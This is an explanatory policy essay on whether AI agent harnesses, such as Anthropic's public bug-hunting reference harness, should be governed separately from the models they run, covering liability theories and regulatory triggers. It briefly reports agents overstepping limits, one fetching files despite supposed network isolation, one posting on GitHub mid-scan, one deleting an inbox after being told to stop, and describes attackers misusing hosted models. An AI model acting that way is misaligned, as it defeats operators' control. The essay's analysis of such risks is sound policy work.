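# Governing AI agent harnesses separately from the models they run

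## What a harness is, and how one came to be released apart from its model

An AI agent harness is the software around an AI model that uses the model's output to carry out tasks. It gives the model tools, splits a large job among several copies of the model and checks the results. The same model can do more in a good harness than in a poor one. Different people often make the model and the harness and release them on different terms. A rule that covers only models can miss the abilities a harness adds, but extending the rule to harnesses means regulating ordinary software, which anyone with a copy can change. The governance problem is to decide whether the model's developer, the harness's author or whoever combines the two is responsible for what the combined system can do.

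In spring 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published a harness for finding security flaws in software but kept its best model for that task from the general public.

### Weights, models and harnesses

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model or alter it with further training. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own servers or a cloud company's, and users send requests over the internet. The developer of a hosted model like this can see what users ask, block some answers and close accounts. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download from its developer, such as the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take them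 back.

A model, whether hosted or downloaded, only turns input into output. If asked to find a flaw in a program, it can return a paragraph about a suspicious line, or a request, in an agreed format, to open another file or run a test. Other software has to carry out that request, and a harness does so in a loop. It assembles the input (instructions, background documents and the history so far), sends it to the model, extracts any tool requests from the reply, checks them against the permitted actions, carries out the allowed ones and adds the results to the history. Then it calls the model again. A well-built harness also limits the number of rounds, shortens the history when it gets too long for the model, and saves a record from which a person can later reconstruct the run.

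Liu's 2026 report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines the harness by four functions. The harness stands between the model's output and any action in the outside world, keeps state between calls to the model, limits which actions the model may choose, and holds memory, observations and the means of recovery outside the model. Liu distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform, which people often lump together with it. The environment is the world in which the agent acts, such as files, browsers and databases. The platform is the channel through which a customer gets the agent, such as a developer's paid interface or an app marketplace. In a search for software flaws, the environment is the code under examination and the machine that runs it, and the platform might be Amazon's cloud service. The harness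 is the program that gives each copy of the model its share of the code and tests the flaws that copy reports.

Different parties control these layers. The cloud company can close an account, the code's owner can fix the code, and the harness's author sets which actions need a person's approval. Liu therefore wants institutions to approve models and systems separately, and to evaluate the model–harness pair, meaning a particular model running in a particular harness. On that view, a finding that a model is safe to release holds only for harnesses like those it was tested in.

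Harnesses are often released separately from models. Of the fourteen agent systems Liu compares, ten carry the permissive MIT or Apache licences, and users generally connect them to another company's model. Anthropic's case was unusual because the company made both the model and the harness, judged the model too dangerous for general release, and gave away a version of the harness.

### Project Glasswing and the tools that followed

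On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it had no plan to make the model generally available and would instead supply it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them used it as a hosted model, through Anthropic or a cloud company, to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

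Anthropic restricted the model because it had already found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers did not know about. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Before offering such models widely, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to refine them first on a less risky Opus model.

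In its earlier bug-hunting work, Anthropic put Claude in a virtual machine with standard debugging tools and no custom harness, so that the results would reflect the model alone. By late May the company had a set of tools worth distributing. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the model's serious findings in open-source projects and confirmed 1,587 as real. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

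In the same update, Anthropic offered three tools, on request, to the security teams of "qualifying customers". The first was a collection of skills, which are written instructions that a model can reuse for recurring work. The second was a harness that helps Claude map a body of code, start scanning agents, sort their findings and write reports. The third was a threat-model builder, which identifies the likely targets of an attack so that the search can start there. Anthropic and its partners had used these tools with Mythos Preview, but the stated aim of the offer was to help customers get the best performance out of "highly capable public models" without a long setup. By Anthropic's account, those models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

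Anthropic said it kept Mythos-class models restricted because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm. It gave no comparable reason for limiting the tools to qualifying customers, and that limit soon ended for at least one version of them.

Anthropic's Defending Code Reference Harness was public by 4 June 2026 at the latest, and by 27 May if the company's guide to securing source code linked to it from the start. *Claude Opus Aims to Revolutionize Source Code Security with LLMs* (Anderson, 2026) reported the guide's release on 27 May. The guide's text, reprinted in English in traeai's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全*, links to a repository with skills and a demonstration harness. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations to the programme and still described the company's tools as available "on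 request, to trusted security teams". Two days later, binyu (2026), a user of the forum Hacker News, posted a link to the repository on the code-sharing site GitHub in *Anthropic's open-source framework for AI-powered vulnerability discovery*. The wording of 2 June suggests that Anthropic ran two channels at once, one for vetted teams and a demonstration version for everybody. It is unclear how much code the two share.

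Anthropic justified publishing the harness by pointing to the backlog of repairs. It argued in the guide that models had made discovery easy to run in parallel, so the bottleneck was now verifying, sorting and patching the flaws. By 22 May it had disclosed 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches. A worked example of the whole process would help defenders with these later steps as well as with discovery. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since users pay for Claude whenever they run the harness on it.

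Access to the restricted model has since widened. Anthropic launched a successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to TechInformed. In August it added Mythos 5 to its hosted scanning product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since October, security professionals have applied for one of three access tiers.

### What the seven stages add to a prompt

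The interactive half of the public repository consists of skills for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and a person approves each action. The autonomous half is a pipeline that runs from start to finish without human involvement between steps. As published, it looks for memory errors in C and C++ programs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. *A reference implementation, and it means it*, an undated ghtrends article on the repository, lists the steps of the loop as recon, find, verify, report and patch. Adding the build that comes first and the removal of duplicates after verification makes seven stages. Anthropic's guide and a conference talk by Eugene Yan, a member of its technical staff, explain the purpose of each kind of step.

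The build stage compiles the target from one fixed version of its source code inside an isolated container. The pipeline uses AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory. The model can then run the program instead of guessing how it would behave from text alone, as it must with a single prompt, and a crash is evidence that does not depend on the model's judgement. Fixing the version matters because the agent may otherwise test the wrong code. One team told Anthropic that a reported flaw came from an old copy of a library, which the agent had downloaded in place of the one in use.

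During recon, an agent surveys the code and divides it into areas so that several agents can search in parallel without all finding the same shallow bugs. Teams that simply added more agents found that returns soon diminished.

In the find stage, the agents search their areas and, where they can, produce a proof of concept, which is an input or program showing that a flaw is real. This improves on a single prompt because the agent learns something about the running program from each failed attempt. More instruction does not always help. Anthropic found that long checklists made discovery worse, and Yan (2026), in *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code*, describes often cutting prompts by about half when a more capable model arrives. The newer model no longer needs some of what the harness contributed to its predecessor.

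A second agent verifies each finding in a fresh container. It receives the code and the proof of concept or written finding, but not the first agent's reasoning, and it initially assumes the finding is false. Anthropic separated finding from verifying after seeing that agents doing both discarded real flaws that an independent check would have confirmed. Among the teams it worked with, an adversarial verifier roughly halved the share of findings that no attacker could exploit, and requiring the verifier to build a working proof of concept brought false positives close to zero. The guide reports these figures as customers' experience, without sample sizes, so they are better evidence that verification helps than of how much it helps.

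Deduplication merges findings that share a root cause. It isn't necessary with a single prompt, but parallel search produces many duplicates. One team that added more agents and focus areas got a large number of issues, most of them repeats.

The report stage has to tell an engineer which findings matter. Models tend to overrate severity, partly because the source code does not show what protects a system in use. One team's security chief said the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us". Anthropic's remedy is to have the model write down its evidence before it rates a finding: whether an attacker can reach the code, how much of the input the attacker controls, and what other conditions must hold. A written threat model supplies the remaining context. Another team had a 40% false positive rate even though its findings were reproducible, because the developers who owned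 the code did not regard those bugs as threats.

The patch stage produces a repair and tests it. According to Yan, the harness replays the original proof of concept to confirm that it now fails, runs the program's existing tests, and then has a fresh agent attack the repaired code. A person approves the change before it is merged.

An attacker would get more from the finding and verifying stages than from patching. Those two stages produce working demonstrations of a flaw, which help both attackers and defenders, while a patch mainly helps people who can change the software. The pipeline also relies heavily on its crash detector. Such tools rarely catch logic bugs, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using models to find these bugs and reports that the simplest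 methods worked best.

### The terms of the public release

Anthropic does not maintain the repository or accept contributions to it. The README describes the autonomous pipeline as "a reference, not a product" and warns that it will not work on every codebase without changes. Users have to adapt the harness themselves to cover other programming languages or types of flaw, and ghtrends interprets that adaptation as the project's purpose. Much of the responsibility therefore shifts to whoever adapts the code and runs it on real software, because they have built their own system and cannot count on Anthropic to fix it if something goes wrong.

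Because the pipeline executes the code it examines, it will not start outside a sandbox, which isolates the program from the rest of the machine, unless the user deliberately overrides the check. The sandbox guards against accidents like those seen by two teams that worked with Anthropic. One team told a model that it had no network access when it did, and the model found that it could fetch files from GitHub. At the other, an agent answered a public GitHub issue in the middle of a scan. The sandbox does not establish whether the user has any right to probe the software, and since the check is in source code that the user holds, a determined person can remove it.

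The skills work with whatever access to Claude the user already has, including access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The harness is the same for every user, but the model and its safeguards depend on the account. An ordinary customer uses a model whose safeguards block some security work. A professional can ask for adjusted safeguards through the verification programme that Anthropic describes in *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. A Glasswing partner could presumably use Mythos Preview. Anthropic sets this access on its own servers or through its cloud partners, and so controls what the harness and model can do together.

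That control disappears if the user connects the harness to another company's model, so the licence matters. Binyu's headline called the project open source, but GitHub detects no standard licence in the repository, and ghtrends advises readers to check the terms before reusing the code. Common open-source licences let people run software alongside anything they like, but a firm that wants to pair this harness with a rival's model has to check whether the repository's own terms allow it. ghtrends describes support for Claude and reports no technical lock that would keep other models out. A competent programmer could quickly remove such a lock from readable source code anyway.

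The licence may also matter less than it seems, because it governs copies of the code, and the method is easy to borrow. In the discussion under binyu's link, a user called tptacek compared harnesses to the jigs woodworkers make for themselves, and thought it sensible to look at Anthropic's version for ideas and then ask for a new one to suit one's own work. Companies in and around Glasswing were already publishing their own designs. Cisco released the specification of its evaluation system, and in July ndurner, a newsletter writer, noted that the payments company Visa had released an open-source harness built on lessons from the programme. Cloudflare, another participant, recommends treating models as interchangeable, using one to find flaws and an entirely different one to validate them.

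Anyone can read Anthropic's harness and imitate it, while the company still chooses who may use its strongest model. A third party can combine the harness design with a competitor's hosted model, or with an open-weight model on private machines where no developer can monitor its use. If that combination finds a flaw that the model alone would have missed, and someone uses the flaw to break into a hospital's network, should the duty to prevent it have fallen on the model's developer, the harness's author, or the person who combined them?

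## The view that control belongs at the model

One answer is to place the duty on the model's supplier, which can see an attack taking shape and cut the attacker off. On this view, the law should treat the harness as ordinary software, which anyone may write and publish without special permission. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an essay for the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, that the firms that give customers access to a model can often catch and stop misuse better than anyone else. They can see new accounts, payments, attempts to hide behind other computers and patterns in the queries long before a regulator could. Stout's main example is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. A bug-hunting harness would leave similar traces, since it sends the model's host a long series of requests containing pieces of the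 target's code.

### The cheapest party to prevent the harm

Stout suggests that these firms may be the "least-cost avoiders" of misuse. Several people can usually prevent a given harm, and the least-cost avoider rule places liability on whoever can do so most cheaply. The idea comes from the economics of tort law, which decides who must pay for an injury when no contract settles the matter, and its main source is Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In an example from Lawfare, a railway puts a farmer's haystacks at risk of fire. If moving the stacks would cost the farmer $1,000 and preventing the fire would cost the railway $100,000, the farmer is the least-cost avoider, even though the railway would start the fire.

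Nobody has figures like these for AI misuse, so the comparison has to be qualitative. Rosenzweig (2024), in *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider*, proposes asking, among other things, which party knows most about the risk, which can best avoid it, and which would least harm legitimate activity by stepping in. A host knows more than the developer of a published harness, who cannot tell who has downloaded the code or what they are scanning with it. The host can also avoid the risk better, since it can refuse a single request or close a single account. It is less clear that a host would do little harm to legitimate activity, because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the sender plans to fix the flaw or exploit it. A host that blocks attackers will therefore also block some defenders.

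When misuse is deliberate, the least-cost avoider might be the attacker, who could simply choose not to attack. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) raises this possibility and calls the search for the least-cost avoider "contested". But the law often can't reach the attacker. Law professor Douglas Lichtman made this argument about internet providers two decades ago in the Cato Institute's *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*. People who wrote worms and viruses hid their tracks, often lived abroad and could never have paid for the damage. Lichtman wanted providers to share the liability because they could spot suspicious traffic, much as a bank spots a stolen credit card. He accepted that this reasoning has limits. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring its lines, but the loss of privacy and of legitimate calls would probably outweigh the benefit.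 Customers may also take less care of their own machines if somebody else is liable.

Lichtman's reasoning fits a host whose customer is an anonymous attacker much better than one whose customer is a known company. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* applies the same least-cost test to a brokerage that uses a general AI model. It finds that the brokerage, partly because it has a compliance team, is better placed than the developer to prevent breaches of securities law.

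A host that can stop misuse may lack a reason to, since attackers pay for their usage like anyone else. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that economics does not justify broadly shielding online platforms from liability, given that platforms make money from bad actors and that automated monitoring is feasible. The same argument seems to apply to companies that sell access to models.

Another argument supports naming one party in advance, even if that party isn't the cheapest avoider in every incident. *Least-Cost Avoidance*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, studies accidents that either of two parties could prevent. If neither can tell which of them a court will consider the cheaper avoider, both take too little care, because one party's precautions reduce the expected liability of both. A host and a harness author who have never dealt with each other are in roughly this position. With a rule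 that named the host, at least the host would know in advance that it was responsible.

### Why the model rather than the harness

Anthropic's release decisions in 2026 followed this view closely. Its *Defend at the pace threats now demand* explains that Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws "carries the greatest potential for misuse in security", so the company is widening access to the model carefully but has made its open-source reference tools available to all security teams. Anthropic also warned at launch that attackers could gain in the short term "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models". The independent programmer Simon Willison accepted the restriction, writing that "the security risks really are credible here" and that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off.

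The case for this split depends on four claims, the most important being that the model limits what any harness can achieve. A harness can give a model more attempts and better feedback, but the model still has to work out the attack. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into exploit primitives, the building blocks of an attack, and combine them into a complete attack. According to Anthropic, it was the first model to reliably break through the sandboxes that protect modern browsers and operating systems, which stopped other models at the time.

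Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, that many of the best-known demonstrations of harnesses used models at or near the frontier. One was Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown flaw. They add that complex harnesses can bring larger gains when the underlying model is better. If so, a weak model in an excellent harness may remain far behind a strong model.

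The evidence on the other side mostly concerns finding flaws. Niels Provos, a security researcher, writes in APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) that he reproduced the kind of discoveries Mythos Preview made, including the old OpenBSD flaw, by running commercial models in his own harness, IronCurtain. He concludes that the capability lies in the harness as well as in the model. Both sides could be right if the model firmly limits the building of complete attacks but limits discovery much less.

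Supporters also point out that few organisations can train a frontier model. Curl and Rozenshtein call model developers "a natural focal point for AI regulation" because later applications depend on the capabilities those developers control. In a concentrated industry, regulators have fewer firms to watch, and those firms have the staff to comply and reputations to protect. If new firms can enter cheaply, however, rules that bind only established firms may push the activity towards less scrupulous ones.

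Writing a harness takes comparatively few resources. Techzine's *No Mythos no problem commodity AI can squash bugs too* reports that the Amsterdam security company Hadrian has released its own set of bug-hunting agents under the permissive MIT licence, and Goemans and colleagues observe that a harness design spreads freely once people know how to build it. A licensing rule would bind Hadrian but do little about a group that writes its harness in private. Goemans and colleagues cite one such group, sponsored by the Chinese state, which built a complex harness around Claude Code in autumn 2025. Anthropic, which hosted the model, was able to disrupt the group's campaign.

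The third claim is that the host can intervene. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that a host can monitor for suspicious queries, verify a user's professional identity before unlocking certain abilities, watch for attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards, and revoke access. Revocation also disables any harness that depends on the account. Ramakrishnan calls these measures "decidedly imperfect" but credits them with substantial protection. Stout describes a case that shows their limits. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had the evidence, but the accounts had already extracted a great deal.

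The last claim is that a public harness helps defenders who lack specialist staff. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced security tools. Withholding the design would hurt the volunteer maintainer of a small software library more than a state intelligence agency, because the agency can design its own harness and the volunteer probably can't.

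This help may be limited. The security firm Bishop Fox notes that Provos had to steer the model by hand when an early run stalled, guide the validation, and confirm through his own analysis that flaws were exploitable. This suggests that a harness saves experts time more than it replaces them, so the organisations with the fewest specialists may benefit least.

### The precedent of Metasploit

Security researchers had a similar argument two decades ago. In October 2003 HD Moore released Metasploit, a free tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Metasploit combines exploits, which take advantage of particular flaws, with payloads, the code that runs once the attacker is in. Moore (2010) explains in *Metasploit and Money* that public exploits of the time were too fragile for professional work. The first version had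 11 exploits, and many people who responded told him it was a terrible idea or badly made.

Critics thought Metasploit helped criminals attack. In TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, written shortly before the project's tenth birthday, the analyst Pete Lindstrom grants that a single organisation can use Metasploit to reduce its own risk, but argues that the tool raises everyone's combined risk because attackers can strike before most organisations have time to patch. Joshua Corman of the internet company Akamai expressed this worry as "HD Moore's Law": "Casual attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit." In August 2012, a working exploit for Java appeared in Metasploit before Java's owner, Oracle, had released a patch.

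Moore defended publication by saying that nearly every recent exploit for browsers and similar programs had appeared in real attacks before Metasploit included it, so publishing gave defenders something criminals already had. Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* (2012) describes his purpose as democratising security. Rapid7 (2012), which had bought Metasploit, added that publishing an exploit had often made vendors release a patch sooner for a flaw they had known about for months.

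The researcher David Litchfield also defended the tool, arguing that criminals would write their own anyway. He knew publication could do harm, because in 2003 the SQL Slammer worm hit 75,000 systems using code based largely on a proof of concept he had presented at a conference. A patch was already available when the worm struck.

Neither side won the argument on evidence. Marcus Ranum of the security company Tenable told TechTarget that he had once been sure Metasploit increased risk, but later came to think that attack tools also pushed owners to harden their systems. He did not believe anyone knew enough to say which effect was larger. TrustedSec's *Mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* recalls the years when browser exploits were "just sitting in Metasploit" and attackers abused Java until its default behaviour had to change. The industry survived the publication of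 exploits, but that does not show that publication made it safer.

The precedent is also awkward for anyone who wants to publish the harness and restrict the model. Rapid7 objected to companies that sold exploits only to chosen groups, saying they imposed their own "value judgment on society". Anthropic makes a similar judgement whenever it decides who may use a Mythos model.

The comparison fails in a more basic way because Metasploit carries known exploits, while a harness directs a search for new ones. According to Securosis, newly public exploits could become Metasploit modules within hours, and vendors and defenders could read those modules too. Someone who uses a harness to find a flaw may be the only person who knows about it. If so, Moore's argument that criminals already have the exploit does not apply, and the vendor is under no pressure to fix the flaw.

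Another difference favours control at the model. Metasploit works as soon as someone installs it, whereas a harness does nothing until the user connects a model, and a host can refuse the connection. Because a harness depends on a model, it can also become more dangerous years after its release, without any change to its code, when a better model comes along.

### Downloaded weights and the hosted lead

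The main objection is that a host has no control over a harness that runs on downloaded weights. Ramakrishnan adds that anyone with a little technical skill can train the safeguards out of an open-weight model. Goemans and colleagues therefore conclude that governing models depends largely on the strongest hosted models staying ahead of open-weight ones.

Users can narrow that lead without a better model by using more computing power on each problem. Goemans and colleagues cite a method of combining many attempts that let a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Harnesses can also narrow the lead. The security-training organisation SANS points to researchers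 who put a mid-tier open-weight model in a purpose-built harness and found ten previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

Proponents of control at the model reply that the best hosted models are still ahead, so an attacker with downloaded weights has to use a weaker one. Stout thinks the gap may now be quarters rather than years. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. On that timeline, restricting a model only gives defenders more time, and Anthropic justifies it as a way to let them start securing the most important systems before similar models become widely available. The delay helps only to the extent that people fix flaws during it, and the backlog of unpatched flaws in May suggests that fixes come slowly.

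A lead over open-weight models also gives little protection if an open-weight model in a good harness can already do serious harm. Goemans and colleagues argue that as the abilities available to everyone improve, more people can cause such harm, even if the most capable systems stay behind a host's controls. A model well short of the frontier might be able to break into a hospital that runs old, unpatched software.

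In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, would let a government block a model's release only if the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. Researchers could test both conditions for bug-hunting by running the same harness on a restricted model, the best public hosted model and the best open-weight model, using software that was not in any of the models' training data. They should also give the open-weight model a larger computing budget in some runs, since an attacker can spend more. They would need to count complete attacks separately from flaws found. If the open-weight model built nearly as many working attacks as the restricted one, the restriction would protect very little. If it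 found many flaws but could rarely exploit them, Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos Preview would stand, and publishing the harness would look fairly safe while that difference lasted.

Records of real intrusions would help show where attackers choose to run their harnesses, which no such experiment can measure. The Chinese group of 2025 used a hosted model, although it could have downloaded an open-weight one, so Anthropic could interfere. If later groups mostly run downloaded weights, hosts will be able to cut off few attackers, however far their best models are ahead of open-weight ones.

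## The view that those who build capable systems should answer for them

A host cannot cut off a harness that runs on downloaded weights, and a model's developer may never see the harness that makes its model dangerous. Some writers on AI policy therefore want whoever builds the combined system to bear part of the duty. They disagree about how the law should identify that builder. One proposal is to measure how much the system adds to the model inside it. The other is to regulate whatever a large enough AI developer does, including the harnesses it writes.

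Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, favour looking at the system. They argue that developers' safety policies and many new laws assume a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computing power used to train it. On that assumption, a developer can test a model before release, find its dangerous abilities and build safeguards against them. The tests become less informative if people can later get more out of the model without improving the model itself. Goemans and colleagues call such improvements non-model gains and describe three kinds: inference gain, systems gain and asset gain.

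### Gains that come after testing

Inference gain comes from using more computing power each time the model runs. The model can work longer on one answer, or produce many answers in parallel and choose among them. A developer has to limit the computing power it uses in tests, and an attacker can exceed that limit. If the attacker has jailbroken a hosted model, the extra computing power may bring out abilities that the developer never saw. The attacker may not need the hosted model, since more computing power lets a smaller open-weight model do some of the same work.

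People produce systems gain by giving a finished model tools or carefully chosen context, having several agents work together, or training the model further for one narrow job. A better harness is one source of this gain. Developers test their models in harnesses, but a model's performance depends heavily on having a harness that suits it, and an outsider may find that harness months after release, when the developer has finished testing.

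Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers lack, such as a secret stock of unpatched flaws, classified weapons data or a government's private network for practising attacks. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. Testers cannot include an asset they are not allowed to see. But few people hold such assets, and many of the holders are governments, so developers could design some of the tests with national security authorities.

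Harness designs are harder to contain than the other two sources of gain. Computing power costs money every time it is used, and owners guard their secret assets. A complicated harness takes expertise and many trial runs to develop, but later developers can skip the trial runs. The idea behind Anthropic's separate verifier can be explained in a sentence, but anyone rebuilding a model's weights from a description would still have to pay for the training.

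Goemans and colleagues want developers to ask in their tests "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of looking for the most a model could ever do. They also want developers to keep testing after release, and to watch code-sharing sites and benchmark leaderboards for new harnesses. Forecasts may help with inference gain, which tends to follow regular trends, but improvements in harnesses are harder to extrapolate. Because even a developer who did all this would not anticipate every harness, Goemans and colleagues want other parties to have duties too.

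### The duties of a system's provider

Proponents of system governance want a system provider to take on some responsibility for safety when its system makes the model significantly more capable, as a third-party coding assistant or general-purpose agent might. The provider would test the whole system for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, as many model developers do now, especially if the system is for coding, AI research or cybersecurity. The provider is well placed to do this because it knows what it has built and can change it, while the model's developer may see only a stream of requests. Someone who builds a language-learning app or a customer service agent would have no obligations beyond existing law, because such systems rarely do anything dangerous that the model could not already do.

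The provider would need help from the model's developer, which would publish what its tests covered and where they fell short. The developer would also keep testing its models in standard harnesses, since it could otherwise use the rule for providers as an excuse to do less. Researchers who modelled such rules report in Fast Company Middle East that a weak standard for downstream applications can let large AI providers reduce their own safety efforts, while a well-calibrated one can strengthen them. Google DeepMind has a commercial interest in sharing responsibility with its customers, although Google would also answer as a provider for systems like Big Sleep.

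Goemans and colleagues concede that it will be hard to find the providers who matter among so many. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts anyone who modifies another party's model as a downstream developer, whether they train it further or build a harness around it. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, which allows such modifications, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. A regulator could not review all of them, but it could start with the few uses where a gain in capability would be dangerous and require those providers to register. Companies that sell automated searches for software flaws advertise them, so these companies would not be hard to list. The list would miss systems built in private and general coding agents that happen to be good at finding flaws.

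Williams and colleagues would wait before imposing duties on downstream developers. They would start with voluntary guidance and require model developers to allow for likely modifications, for instance by leaving a safety margin in their tests. They would regulate downstream developers directly if modified models still caused enough harm. In early 2025 they found verifiable examples of such harm "surprisingly scarce". The Chinese state-sponsored campaign of that autumn, which used a purpose-built harness around Claude Code, is a clearer example than any they had.

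### Whether "significant" can work as a trigger

Goemans and colleagues do not define the "significant" gain that would make a provider responsible. Williams and colleagues want any criterion to track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many people. They compare many candidate criteria, most of them designed with further training in mind. The table applies five of them to a harness.

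| Possible trigger | In its favour | Problem when the modification is a harness |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's revenue or staff | Easy to measure | Misses a small team with an excellent harness |
| Computing power spent on the modification | Easy to measure | A harness needs no training, so the figure may be close to zero |
| Rise in the cost of running the model | Catches harnesses that make many attempts | Misses a harness that does better with fewer attempts |
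| Gain on benchmarks | Closer to the risk | Someone has to test the system, and can do so only after building it |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Puts different improvements on one scale | Hard to measure and interpret |

A harness's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. If a harness raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, and a model trained with five times the compute would also have scored 60% in the old harness, the gain is five. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most of the techniques examined had gains above five and many had gains above 20. A cut-off at five would therefore have covered most of those techniques, dangerous or not. A harness can also greatly improve a model's score on a general coding benchmark without helping it write exploits.

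A more workable trigger would refer to what the model's developer has already claimed. Williams and colleagues list one based on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A provider would come under the rules if its changes broke the conditions the argument depends on. Suppose a developer releases a model partly because, in a named harness and with $1,000 of computing power per target, it never built a working attack on an up-to-date browser. A provider has made a significant change if its system builds such an attack within the same budget, but not if it only finds twice as many minor bugs. Either party could check the result if the developer publishes the harness and the budget along with its claim.

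Providers could still escape by not testing their harnesses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), raises this problem for model developers. If discovering a dangerous property brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. A provider that suspects its harness makes attacks much easier would have the same reason.

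Williams and colleagues partly solve this by considering what a downstream developer had reason to believe. Their rule would apply only to modifications of an already regulated model. It would cover developers who knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way, or who made any other change that they had reason to believe could create unacceptable risk. A warning from the model's original developer could be such a reason, as could a large improvement at tasks that matter in high-risk fields. A company that advertises its harness as the best way to find exploitable flaws could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect such a risk. Developers covered by the rule would register with a regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken steps to reduce it.

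Aviation regulators already work in roughly this way. Anyone who wants to make a major change to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate and has to test how the new part affects the whole aircraft. Minor changes get lighter treatment. But the regulator knows which aircraft will carry the part, whereas a harness may run on a dozen current models and on future ones. The same harness can also help one model and hurt another. In *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026), the same framework of agent controls raised a frontier model's score by 16 points and lowered a mid-sized model's by about 11 on prior-authorisation tasks, in which an insurer decides whether to approve treatment. A certificate for a harness would therefore have to specify the model, and the user would need a new certificate after switching models.

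### Reliable agents and dangerous agents

Liu, whose recommendations are not official United Nations policy, also wants regulators to look at the model and harness together, but Liu's concern is agents that make mistakes or escape their operators' control. One agent kept deleting a security researcher's inbox after the researcher told it to stop. Small faults also add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

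Liu's first remedy is for institutions to document each harness's loop, tools, permissions, memory files, sandbox, record-keeping rules and connection to a model. After an accident, investigators could then work out how the model's output had turned into an action. An agent would have only the tools and credentials its task required, and a person would approve high-impact actions. After the agent had read something untrusted, such as a web page or an email, the harness would block sensitive actions or refer them to a person, whatever the model proposed. Operators could also stop an agent halfway through a task and resume it later without repeating a destructive step.

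Riskier agents would need more assurance. An agent that only reads internal documents would need less than one that changes code, sends messages or handles personal data. Liu would also consider how much the agent does unsupervised and whether anyone can reverse its actions. For higher-risk agents, regulators and public buyers would want evidence from complete runs of the model and harness together, including an analysis of failed runs.

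A bug-hunting harness could meet all these requirements and still be an excellent tool for an attacker, because criminals also want an agent that stays on task, keeps good records and stops when told to. A carelessly built email assistant could fail every requirement and leak its owner's messages without giving the model any ability that its developer would think of restricting. Liu's rules suit organisations that want their agents to behave well and will cooperate with an inspector, but a rule about dangerous capability has to work on people who want the dangerous result.

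Measures that make agents more reliable can also make attacks worse. Liu argues that good constraints increase what an agent can do, because an agent that tracks its progress and recovers from errors can finish longer jobs. A standard that improved every harness this way would also improve the ones attackers copy. Liu also wants public funding for open reference harnesses, so that poorer institutions can build dependable agents without relying on systems they cannot inspect. That is a strong argument for publication if the concern is reliability, but a regulator concerned about attacks also has to find out what a reference harness can break into when connected to a strong model.

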